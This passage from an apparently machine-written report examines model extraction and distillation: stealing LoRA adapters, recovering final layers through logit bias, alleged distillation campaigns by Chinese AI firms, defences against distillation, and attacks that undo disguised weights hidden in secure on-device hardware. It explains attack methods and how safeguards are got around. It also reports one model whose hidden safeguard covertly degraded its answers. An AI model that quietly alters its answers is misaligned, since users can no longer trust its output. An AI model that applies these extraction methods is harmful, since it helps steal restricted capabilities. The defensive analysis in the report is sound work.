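Someone who has the base model needs to learn only what the adapter changed, whereas copying an unknown model from scratch means learning everything from its answers, including how to recognise an edge or parse a sentence.

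The change is also small. In ViT-Base, the image model that Wang and colleagues used, a rank-4 adapter for a typical weight matrix holds about 1% as many numbers as the matrix. The number of queries needed may not fall in proportion, because it also depends on how well the queries cover the subject.

Researchers noticed the advantage of a known base well before LoRA. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), both the provider and the attacker fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google had published. The copies reached high accuracy, generally with as many queries as the provider had used training examples. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021) covers an even easier case for the attacker, a single private layer on top of a public model. When the provider left the public part unchanged, the attacker could make a close copy with few queries,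 which looked just like legitimate use.

### What StolenLoRA recovered

Wang and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters on five image datasets. Their attacker knew the category names, used an image generator to make pictures of each category, and trained a new adapter using the victim's answers to at most 10,000 queries. They ran the attack with both the victim's base model and a different version of ViT-Base.

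They define the success rate as the copy's accuracy divided by the original's. On indoor scenes, for example, the original classified 85.52% of the test images correctly and the best copy 82.61%, so the success rate was 82.61/85.52, or 96.60%. These are the best StolenLoRA results for each collection, in per cent:

| Images | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, same base | Success rate | Copy's accuracy, different base | Success rate |
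|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.09 | 75.35 | 85.54 | 50.14 | 56.92 |
| Everyday objects | 94.47 | 89.30 | 94.53 | 65.01 | 68.82 |
| Indoor scenes | 85.52 | 82.61 | 96.60 | 65.07 | 76.09 |
| Food | 91.07 | 80.57 | 88.47 | 44.53 | 48.90 |
| Flowers | 98.66 | 93.74 | 95.01 | 61.16 | 61.99 |

In Wang and colleagues' results, the attack reaches 96.60% when the attacker has the same base model as the victim, and at most 76.09% with a different base. Their abstract contradicts these results by reporting 96.60% for an attacker with a different base.

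An older attack that sends ordinary web photographs depended on the base even more. Its copy of the bird classifier was 70.95% accurate with the victim's base and 6.77% accurate with the other one. The substitute was also a worse model, pre-trained on a smaller image collection than the victim's and without using labels, which may explain some of the gap. The team tried only one alternative base, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different base from the effect of using a worse one.

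Another older method stayed below 3% accuracy on all five collections, even with the victim's base. This method generates its own images without information about what the categories look like, and it normally needs far more than 10,000 queries.

The success rate also includes whatever the attacker could have achieved without the victim. An attacker who asks an image generator for a picture of a kingfisher already has a label for it, and can train the public base model on the picture without querying the victim. That would be relearning, and the adapter would have leaked nothing. A fairer measure of theft would subtract the score of a model trained on the same pictures without the victim's answers.

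These classifiers are very different from a language model's virology module. The indoor-scene classifier chooses among 67 categories that the attacker can list in advance, so 10,000 queries allow about 150 for each. Nobody can list a virology module's possible answers this way. Its useful answers may run to pages, and the ones that led the developer to withhold it may answer questions that the attacker doesn't know to ask.

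The team saw signs of this problem in one of their own tests, where they trained a near-perfect copy on a different base using the victim's original training images. The copy's predictions stayed close to the victim's on pictures from the task but diverged more on general web images. StolenLoRA is good evidence that an approved user needs few resources to copy a narrow skill from a module on a public base, but it provides little evidence about copying a broad one.

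### Giving the attacker less consistent answers

A classifier usually returns a probability for every category, which gives an attacker more information than the winning label alone. Returning only the label, an obvious defence, had a modest effect here. With the same base, the accuracy of one copy of the bird classifier fell from 75.35% to 67.00%. With a different base, the accuracy of one copy of the object classifier rose from 51.75% to 56.69%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the label-only answers kept the object copy from fitting the artificial pictures too closely.

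StolenLoRA also proposes a defence. The provider trains two adapters for the same task, rewarding them for accuracy and for giving different probabilities from each other, and picks one at random to answer each query. An attacker then has to imitate two models at once without knowing which one gave each answer.

On the bird images with the same base, the defence cut the older web-photograph attack from 70.90% to 20.78%. The simpler form of StolenLoRA lost 22.95 percentage points. The more selective form, which saves its queries for pictures that are hard for the copy to classify, lost only 9.63 points and would still have been right on more than 60% of the images. A provider should judge the defence by that last figure, since a serious attacker will use the best method.

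The provider has to train and store a second adapter, and a customer who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. Making the adapters more different from each other can also make them less accurate. Wang and colleagues plot the provider's accuracy against the copy's but do not give a figure for how much accuracy the provider loses.

High accuracy also limits how much two adapters can differ. If each labels 88% of the bird pictures correctly, both must be right, and therefore agree, on at least 76% of them. On those pictures they can differ only in the probabilities they give the wrong answers.

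### Adapters on language models

Two studies from 2026 are closer to language models, though both mostly concern text classifiers. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider a company that owns an adapter and a customer who owns the private examples for training it. Cryptographic protocols let the two train the adapter together while hiding the examples from the company, but some of these protocols show the customer intermediate results at every step.

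Xie and colleagues showed that the results of one step are enough to copy the adapter. They used rank-4 adapters on RoBERTa-large, a public language model, and measured how often the copy chose the same label as the original. As a baseline, they also trained a model on the customer's own examples (16 for each label) with no access to the adapter. The table gives the agreement with the original, in per cent:

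| Task | No access to the adapter | Copy from output scores | Copy from output scores, with 512 extra sentences | Copy from internal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.6 | 93.2 | 97.8 | 99.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 92.2 | 93.8 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| News topics | 89.8 | 90.0 | 95.3 | 98.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 72.4 | 66.7 | 87.8 | 93.0 |

The 99.2% agreement overstates how much was copied, because judging whether a film review is favourable is so easy that a customer who copied nothing would still agree with the original 90.6% of the time. The last row is more informative because the task is harder and the baseline lower. There, a copy made from the scores on the customer's own examples did worse than the baseline, but adding 512 public sentences raised agreement to 87.8%.

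A public service would not normally reveal internal values, so the two columns for output scores are closer to what an ordinary query interface shows. Xie and colleagues propose encrypting the whole training process so that the customer sees no intermediate results, but that doesn't help a provider whose product is the adapter's answers.

Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, compared a service's output scores with those of its public base model to learn about the private part. They identified the general type of adaptation, such as LoRA or a retrained top layer, in 8 of 12 test cases on BERT and 21 of 24 on RoBERTa, where guessing would be right one time in four. They could also often tell whether two services were running the same private adapter. In a test with five services, when set to catch 95% of true matches, the method wrongly matched 10%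 of non-matching pairs. A provider might use such a test to recognise a stolen adapter.

Knowing the adapter's type did not reduce the number of queries needed to copy it. An attacker who first worked out the type needed 200 queries in each of three runs to agree with the original on 80% of inputs, while one who distilled the model without this step needed 100. In a separate comparison, the best copy in adapter form was right 51.7% of the time on a task with three possible answers, where guessing is right about a third of the time.

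Rounding the scores to two decimal places, or returning only the highest ones, made no measurable difference to what Yao and colleagues could infer about the adapter. When only labels were returned, their method did no better than chance. StolenLoRA, however, worked almost as well with only labels, so an interface that hides how an adapter is built may still let someone copy its behavior.

Yao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a conversational model. They identified the type of adaptation every time from the scores behind one-word answers, but only half the time when the model wrote freely. Neither they nor Xie and colleagues tried to copy an adapter for an open-ended skill such as writing software exploits.

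### Exact recovery of one layer

All these attackers settled for a functional copy. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered actual weights by querying commercial language models. They obtained the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in total. As with the two matrices of a LoRA adapter, many versions of this layer produce the same behaviour, so they recovered it only up to a linear transformation. After allowing for that transformation, the recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones.

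The final layer turns the model's internal vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the vector (32,000 tokens against 4,096 numbers in one version of Meta's LLaMA), so the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the vector has numbers. With enough scores, an attacker can work out the length of the vector, called the model's width, and then the layer itself. OpenAI's interface showed users the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let them raise or lower the score of any token (*logit bias*). Users could combine these two features to recover the full set of scores.

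Carlini and colleagues recovered only the width for two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, at a cost of about $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed both widths. Carlini and colleagues did not extract the whole layer, which they estimated would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

The method recovers only the final layer because the steps before it are not linear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it past them. LoRA adapters are usually in those earlier layers, as are the GRAM modules, so this attack would not recover either.

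The team's announcement, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how providers responded after the researchers warned them in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combine logit bias with token probabilities, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic was not exposed because it had never offered logit bias.

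Later work supports the team's caution. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, studied an interface that lets users set a logit bias but returns only the chosen token, without probabilities. They still recovered the output layer of a small public model, partly because computers round numbers when they add the bias. In their tests, changing the order of the arithmetic removed the leak caused by rounding, but the choice of token can still reveal differences between token scores.

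A provider can also change the scores slightly so that an attacker misjudges the model's width, as *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes. Or it can withhold probabilities altogether. Users on OpenAI's developer forum reported in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that none of the company's reasoning models since o1-preview had returned them.

### When the interface returns only text

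Removing scores and controls can block exact recovery, but a language model has to return text, and an attacker can train on that text. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of copying a model from its text alone. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers from a 70-billion-parameter one. With 1,000 queries, the copies averaged between 55.8% and 61.1% on six benchmarks. The smaller model was already a capable assistant, so these scores don't show how much it gained from the larger one. More queries did not reliably help. The team tried four of the methods with up to 10,000 queries, and two of them ended up less accurate than they had been with 100.

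Liu and colleagues also tested ten defences, and none worked against every attack it was tested against. One defence, which altered the answers, spoiled the copy made by one attack but had little effect on two others. Hidden marks, meant to let a provider recognise a model trained on its answers, often did not survive the training. Two of the detectors for suspicious queries caught an attack that generated its own follow-up questions but mostly missed one that took its questions from ordinary collections.

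## Distillation of frontier models through ordinary access

Liu and colleagues trained their copies on only the text of a larger model's answers. American developers accuse Chinese competitors of copying their best commercial models in the same way, with millions of queries instead of thousands. If the developers are right, these campaigns are the largest real test so far of whether people who can only buy a model's answers can copy its capabilities.

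Distillation has accepted uses. Developers distil their own models, and Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that academics routinely distil commercial ones in their research. Developers object when people use distillation to build a competing model, which their terms of service forbid.

### What the American agencies allege

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), the US signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies, published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to the agencies, these six companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies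 call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

Most of the capabilities they list are commercial, such as software engineering, mathematics, legal work, customer service and creative writing. They also list step-by-step reasoning and agentic functions, meaning the ability to carry out a task over many steps with software tools.

The agencies recommend three countermeasures. Developers should watch for unusual prompts, accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at maximum usage. They should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. They should also share information with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread across several services may look harmless to each of them.

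### Source models that came too late

The advisory's entry on DeepSeek has a problem with its dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Eight of the twelve source models came out after that:

| Source model in the DeepSeek entry | Release |
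|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |

DeepSeek cannot have used any of these to train the original R1. The last three also fall outside the period the agencies give, on any normal reading of "mid-2025".

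The agencies may have had later versions in mind. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 on 21 August. These versions could have been trained on outputs from Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, and just possibly GPT-5, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after all of them. Or the agencies may have merged evidence about several campaigns into one list and attributed it to DeepSeek's two best-known models.

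The MiniMax entry has the same fault. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2 model, which was released on 27 October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The Moonshot entry also lists gpt-oss-20b as a source, a model that OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on.

The advisory is therefore poor evidence about which answers went into which model. In particular, it doesn't show that R1, whose release alarmed American developers and investors in January 2025, owed its abilities to Claude, Gemini or Grok. This doesn't clear the companies, since Anthropic has separately reported distillation by five of the six, all except StepFun. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report had stated that the figure covered only V3's final training run,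 not the earlier research.

### What the developers counted

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. A second disclosure in June concerned Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the Alibaba campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks.

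| Company | Capabilities it copied, according to the agencies | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation | Over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | Reasoning, software engineering | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Software engineering, mathematics | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Legal work, writing, question answering, agentic functions | Over 150,000 |

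DeepSeek, the most famous of the four, had by far the fewest exchanges at 150,000, while MiniMax had 13 million. For comparison, DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes using about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. But some exchanges are more useful for training than others. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and a developer can use such grades to train a model by trial and error. Each grade might be a single number, so this kind of distillation needs very little text.

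Anthropic found MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. Anthropic then released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model. A developer that launches a valuable new module should expect similar distillation attempts.

Google reports smaller figures and a wider range of suspects. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google attributes such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world. It also warns that competitors may target custom models, such as one a firm has tuned for financial analysis. A model like that resembles a single commercial module. According to The News, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to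 collect the outputs of American models for distillation.

Only the developers hold the logs, so outsiders cannot check these counts or the attributions, and the developers compete with the companies they accuse. SCSP therefore presents the figures as allegations. It also notes that they are lower bounds covering different periods, so the table is a rough guide to which company took the most.

### How much distillation explains

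China's government rejected the advisory within a day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it unfounded accusations and smears and attributed Chinese AI to the country's technological self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, observed that Mao answered none of the specific allegations and that none of the companies was known to have done so. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

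During peer review of DeepSeek's R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, the company's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by those models.

Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. But she thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, mostly by supplying data, but the company still has to build and train its own model. Toner warns against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese progress is all theft.

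Benchmark scores don't show how much distillation has helped Chinese models. SCSP reproduces a chart that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. On its scale, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. If the advisory's chronology is roughly right, the gap was growing while several of the campaigns were under way. The campaigns may still have helped, because the gap might have grown faster without them. SCSP cautions that such data cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

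Better evidence would come from seeing what happens when a developer loses access to the answers of American models. This may have happened to Z.AI, which had planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026. The release was late, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that at least one company had come to depend on those answers. However, the claim rests on one source, and in the same week Z.AI released another model, built on an older one, which it says matches much larger models thanks to a new design.

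### Policy in late 2026

In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote a memo accusing China of industrial-scale distillation. Security Management reported that he promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and work with them on good practice. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to the House Select Committee on China, the bill would set up a process for the government to deter such copying. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

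The government had also not used its trade blacklist, the Entity List, against anyone over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Zhipu was already on the list. In a joint report on Chinese models published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This is a stronger claim than Toner's. The committees recommended penalizing illicit extraction.

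The rule that did take effect, on 19 November, requires a licence for Chinese companies to access large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. This affects distillation indirectly, because a company that has collected millions of answers still needs chips to train a model on them. The Business Times' source expected the rule to delay Z.AI's flagship further, into 2027.

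All these measures target foreign rivals. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, defines adversarial distillation as requiring both unauthorised access and a link to a foreign adversary. A domestic laboratory that distilled a virology module it had legitimate access to would meet neither condition. The developer could close the laboratory's account and sue for breach of contract, but the copy would still exist.

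### What distillation can take from a module

As with StolenLoRA, a distiller can copy a module only from answers produced while the module is on, so they need an authorised account or someone willing to sell answers from one. They could realistically get an account by fraud. Anthropic lists security research programmes, along with educational accounts and start-ups, among the kinds of account that distillers exploit most often. The security research programmes are the closest thing Anthropic has to a higher tier for cybersecurity, and an attacker who wants a restricted capability has a strong reason to apply for the tier that includes it.

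A developer can revoke a user's access to a module on its own server in seconds, but it has no control over a copy already in someone else's weights. The Homeland Security Committee notes that someone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

Zhipu's newest model is the most worrying example in the public record. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu of distilling the cybersecurity capabilities of leading American models. According to the House committees, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's model could build complete exploits on its own, at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

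The advisory names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus among the models from which Zhipu (Z.AI) took billions of tokens. Neither is reserved for vetted users the way Mythos Preview was. If most of the copied skill came from these two, Zhipu got close to a restricted model by copying less restricted ones. That wouldn't count as a failure of modules, because nobody had removed the capability from GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus. A base model without a cybersecurity module would have given Zhipu less to copy. It is also unknown how much Zhipu's own engineers contributed.

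### Help from harmless answers

A user can gain something from the model even if the module never runs for them. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues fine-tuned open models on a safeguarded frontier model's answers to harmless questions. The open models improved at a task that the frontier model would have refused to help with. On average, the training closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and a frontier model without safeguards. For example, if the open model had scored 20 on a test and the unrestricted model 70, the fine-tuned model would have scored about 40.

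Filters that check each answer for danger cannot prevent this, because no single answer is dangerous. The study also found that more capable frontier models produced a larger effect, so the problem may grow even if safeguards stay just as strict.

It is less clear what this means for a withheld module, because the frontier model in the study had the restricted knowledge in its weights and was only prevented from expressing it. A base trained with GRAM would have much less of that knowledge, so its harmless answers might teach less. But some of the benefit may come from general skill at explaining and solving technical problems, which the base must keep to be useful. To separate these explanations, someone would have to repeat the experiment using the same model with its module on and then off, asking only harmless questions. Until then, a developer can reasonably claim that switching a module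 off prevents direct distillation of it, but not that the base's answers are useless to someone trying to build the same capability.

### Vetting and monitoring accounts

To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar requests that concentrate on a few valuable skills, and for accounts that act together. A single request of this kind usually looks harmless. In Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared detection to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

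A restricted tier has much less traffic in which to hide distillation. Anthropic's Red Team Access allows at most 75 people per organisation by default. To match Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges, each of the 75 would have to send about 45,000, which a provider would almost certainly notice. But copying a narrow skill takes far fewer. StolenLoRA used at most 10,000 queries, or about 130 per person, which a busy professional could send in a week or two of legitimate work.

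Specialist tiers also make distillation harder to detect from the traffic patterns that Anthropic relies on. Thousands of similar questions about one technical subject are suspicious from a general subscriber but expected from a virology laboratory. The provider would have to rely less on those patterns and more on knowing who its customers are and what they are working on.

By October 2026, Anthropic had closed tens of thousands of accounts that it linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began, according to a Chinese news report on the company's October post (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). These figures show that Anthropic can act quickly once it notices a campaign, but not what share of campaigns it notices.

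Closing distillers' accounts also costs providers money, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away their traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens, and admits that a provider's easiest course is to do nothing. If only one provider acts, distillers can move to another. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues for government action partly on these grounds.

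### Hiding the reasoning

Current models usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This is the most valuable part for a distiller, because it shows the student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Providers have therefore stopped showing it in full. Google summarises Gemini's reasoning before users see it, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests fear of distillation is the likely reason.

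Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. According to 许, the first student solved 80.4% of the problems and the second solved 71.8%. That difference is substantial at this level, since the share of unsolved problems rises from 19.6% to 28.2%. But the second student still programs well. The summaries may have taught it a lot, but we can't tell how much without its score before training.

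Attackers have tried to recover the full reasoning, so Anthropic now protects it in several ways. On recent models, many customers can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation that contain reasoning. Classifiers block attempts to extract it. Anthropic sets tighter limits on accounts with repeated attempts, and since late September it has also charged them for blocked requests. Anthropic estimates from early evidence that these methods together have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%.

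This is a large reduction in the data that distillers obtain, but it doesn't measure the ability of the models they train, which may fall by less. In the experiment with summaries, a student model still did well without any of the full reasoning. Anthropic is also judging its own defences, and it can count only the extraction it detects.

Safeguards against distillation also affect honest customers. Anthropic acknowledges on its support page that there are legitimate reasons to edit the earlier part of a conversation, and some developers have had to rewrite their software. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that could still be up to 1,000 in every million, and the customer pays for those as well. Hidden reasoning is also harder to check. A scientist who uses a virology module may want to see why it recommends one experiment over another, and a summary may leave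 out the step that was wrong.

For some modules, the main thing to protect is facts that few people know, rather than the reasoning. Those facts will appear in the module's final answers, which authorised users must be able to read.

### Answers that teach less

Another approach is to leave the answers readable but make them bad training material. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues do this while the model is writing. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Their method adjusts the odds with the help of a small stand-in for the attacker's student:

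score(t) = log p(t)/τ + λΔ(t)

Here p(t) is the probability the model gives to token t, and τ is the temperature, which sets how random its choices are. Δ(t) estimates how much worse a student model would get at a chosen task if it trained on t. The developer sets λ, which controls how strongly Δ(t) affects the choice of token. When two tokens would serve the reader about equally well, the model is more likely to choose the one that would harm a student more.

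Savani and colleagues tested this on mathematical problems, using a seven-billion-parameter teacher and a three-billion-parameter student from a different model family than the stand-in. The student learned considerably less from the altered reasoning than from ordinary reasoning by a teacher of the same accuracy. But the teacher's own accuracy falls as λ increases. The provider must also run the stand-in twice for every token and choose in advance which task to protect.

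That evidence comes from small models and one kind of student training. An attacker can train differently, discard answers that look odd, or have another model rewrite them. Liu and colleagues tested a defence that alters answers, but it did little against some attacks. Google says it has real-time defences that can degrade a student model's performance, but its report gives no measurements.

Altered answers also make a model harder to trust. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a hidden safeguard that changed its answers to suspected distillation attempts. Honest researchers could not tell whether a poor answer reflected the model's ability or the safeguard. In June 2026 the company apologised for "the wrong trade-off" (WinBuzzer, 2026) and replaced the hidden changes with a visible switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that developers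 subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

The agencies' advice would be particularly risky in a tier for vetted specialists. Toner warns that measures against distillation are likely to catch legitimate users, and the heaviest users of a cybersecurity module may be the people who defend hospitals or power grids. If the provider deliberately gives them a slightly wrong answer, a flaw could go unrepaired. With a separable module, it would be safer to switch the module off for a suspicious request and tell the user. A distiller then learns only from the base model, and an honest user knows to ask for a review.

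## Modules hidden on the user's own device

A provider can switch a module off during a suspicious session only if the module runs on the provider's machines, but some customers need to run it on their own. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes companies that don't want to send confidential data to a model provider, and cars and robots that need responses faster than a distant server can send them. Phones can now also run a model on their own chips, as Apple's do with small adapters.

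Users who aren't cleared for a module don't have to be given it, so local deployment is mainly a problem when customers may use a module but shouldn't be able to copy it. For example, a hospital with an unprotected virology module on its own server could pass the file to anyone. Local deployment is also a problem if a manufacturer puts every module on every device and unlocks only those each customer qualifies for. The user then already has the withheld parameters, and only the protection around them prevents their use.

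### What a trusted execution environment can hold

A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, blocks access even by the device's operating system. Before sending a model, the developer's server requests a signed report from the TEE proving that the TEE is genuine. The device then downloads the encrypted weights, and the decryption key goes directly to the TEE. If the whole model runs there, the device's owner sees only its inputs and outputs.

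A white-box attacker can read a model's weights, while a black-box attacker can only send it queries. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues) presents the goal of hiding modules on the device as reducing a white-box attacker to a black-box one. Even if this succeeds completely, the attacker can still attempt the kind of query-based copying that worked in StolenLoRA, with no server log to reveal it.

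TEEs are small and slow. Those on consumer devices often have about 128 megabytes of protected memory, whereas a model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Most also cannot use the device's graphics chip, which multiplies matrices far faster than an ordinary processor. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that running a model entirely inside the TEE takes 112 times as long as normal, which would be unacceptable to a customer who chose local deployment for speed.

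### Why the weights leave the protected area

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that multiplying by weight matrices makes up about two thirds of a language model's computation. Another quarter goes to comparing tokens in the attention mechanism, and everything else takes less than 8%. Designers therefore keep the light operations in the TEE and run the heavy multiplications on the graphics chip. Since the device's owner can read that chip's memory, the TEE disguises the weights before sending them and corrects the results it gets back.

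One way to disguise a weight matrix W is to add a matrix of random numbers, R. For an input X, the graphics chip computes X(W + R), and the TEE subtracts XR:

X(W + R) − XR = XW

A completely random R hides W well, but the TEE then has to calculate XR, which is as much work as calculating XW, so using the graphics chip saves it no work. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* to explain why practical schemes need disguises with some regular structure. The structure lets the TEE make the correction with little computation, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to look for.

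### Early schemes and their failure

Some early systems left the layers outside the TEE readable and undisguised. DarkneTZ, for example, protected only the last few layers of a model. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues examined schemes that shield part of a model, grouping them by which layers they shielded. They showed that the private model's similarity to a public one helped an attacker get around the protection.

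Later schemes disguised the exposed matrices with lightweight operations that the TEE can reverse with almost no computation. TransLinkGuard shuffles a matrix's columns into a secret order. SOTER multiplies the weights by a secret number, and TSQP also relies on scaling.

A column of a weight matrix is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. Wang and colleagues pointed out that shuffling changes the order of these arrows and scaling changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. Their attack, ArrowMatch, used the directions to undo the disguise in five published schemes. On average, the attacker's model was 1.67 times as accurate as one built without the disguised weights. Attackers who had the undisguised weights reached 1.70 times, so the schemes gave almost no protection.

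### How a public copy gives the disguise away

The directions matter because most developers fine-tune a published language model, since training one from scratch is expensive. Fine-tuning has to preserve the general knowledge already in the weights and usually changes them only slightly, so each private column still points in nearly the same direction as its counterpart in the public reference copy.

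An attacker who has the public copy therefore knows roughly what the disguise hides. Suppose someone shuffles the pages of a textbook's new edition and removes the page numbers. A reader with the old edition can put most pages back in order, because most of the text is the same, and can then read the new passages too. The public copy similarly helps the attacker remove the disguise, which also exposes the private changes.

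Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, tested how much the choice of public copy matters. They attacked a disguised GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that had been fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Using the original GPT-2 as the public copy, they matched every protected column to its counterpart, and the reconstructed model was 91.06% accurate. Using an independently trained model of the same design, they matched only 0.09% of columns, and accuracy fell to 51.83%, about the same as guessing.

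So a developer could block this attack by fine-tuning from a model that nobody outside has. Fine-tuning from a public model and keeping its name secret is a weaker defense, because Zhou et al. and Wang et al. both expect attackers to identify the model with existing fingerprinting methods.

Tiered systems have a particular problem here, because a user who receives the base in readable form can compare it with any disguised weights on the device, even if the base was never public. If the disguised weights are the base with a LoRA adapter added, the two sets will resemble each other. A FlexOlmo expert would probably also resemble the base's feedforward block, since it starts as a copy of it. A GRAM module has no counterpart in the base, so it might not have this weakness. These are inferences from the designs, as none of the attack studies tested such modules.

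### ArrowCloak

Wang and colleagues also proposed ArrowCloak, a defence against their own attack. It changes the arrows' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret column to each column of a matrix, and it also scales and shuffles the columns. The TEE needs only one small extra calculation to correct the result, because the multiples are all of the same column. In the team's tests, ArrowMatch did little better against this defence than an attacker without the weights, and the model ran 2.83 times as fast as one entirely inside the TEE.

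The shared secret column was also the weakness. A single disguised column looks unrelated to the public copy, but a matrix has hundreds or thousands of columns that all contain the same added column, and this repetition is visible when they are examined together. Once an attacker can discount it, the columns again resemble the public copy.

Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in August 2026, a year after its publication. They used the public copy and the disguised weights, and needed no queries or training examples. These are their results for three classifiers, in per cent:

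| Model and task | Original's accuracy | Reconstruction's accuracy | Same answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, everyday images | 92.37 | 90.78 | 94.39 |
| BERT, film reviews | 91.63 | 91.86 | 99.54 |
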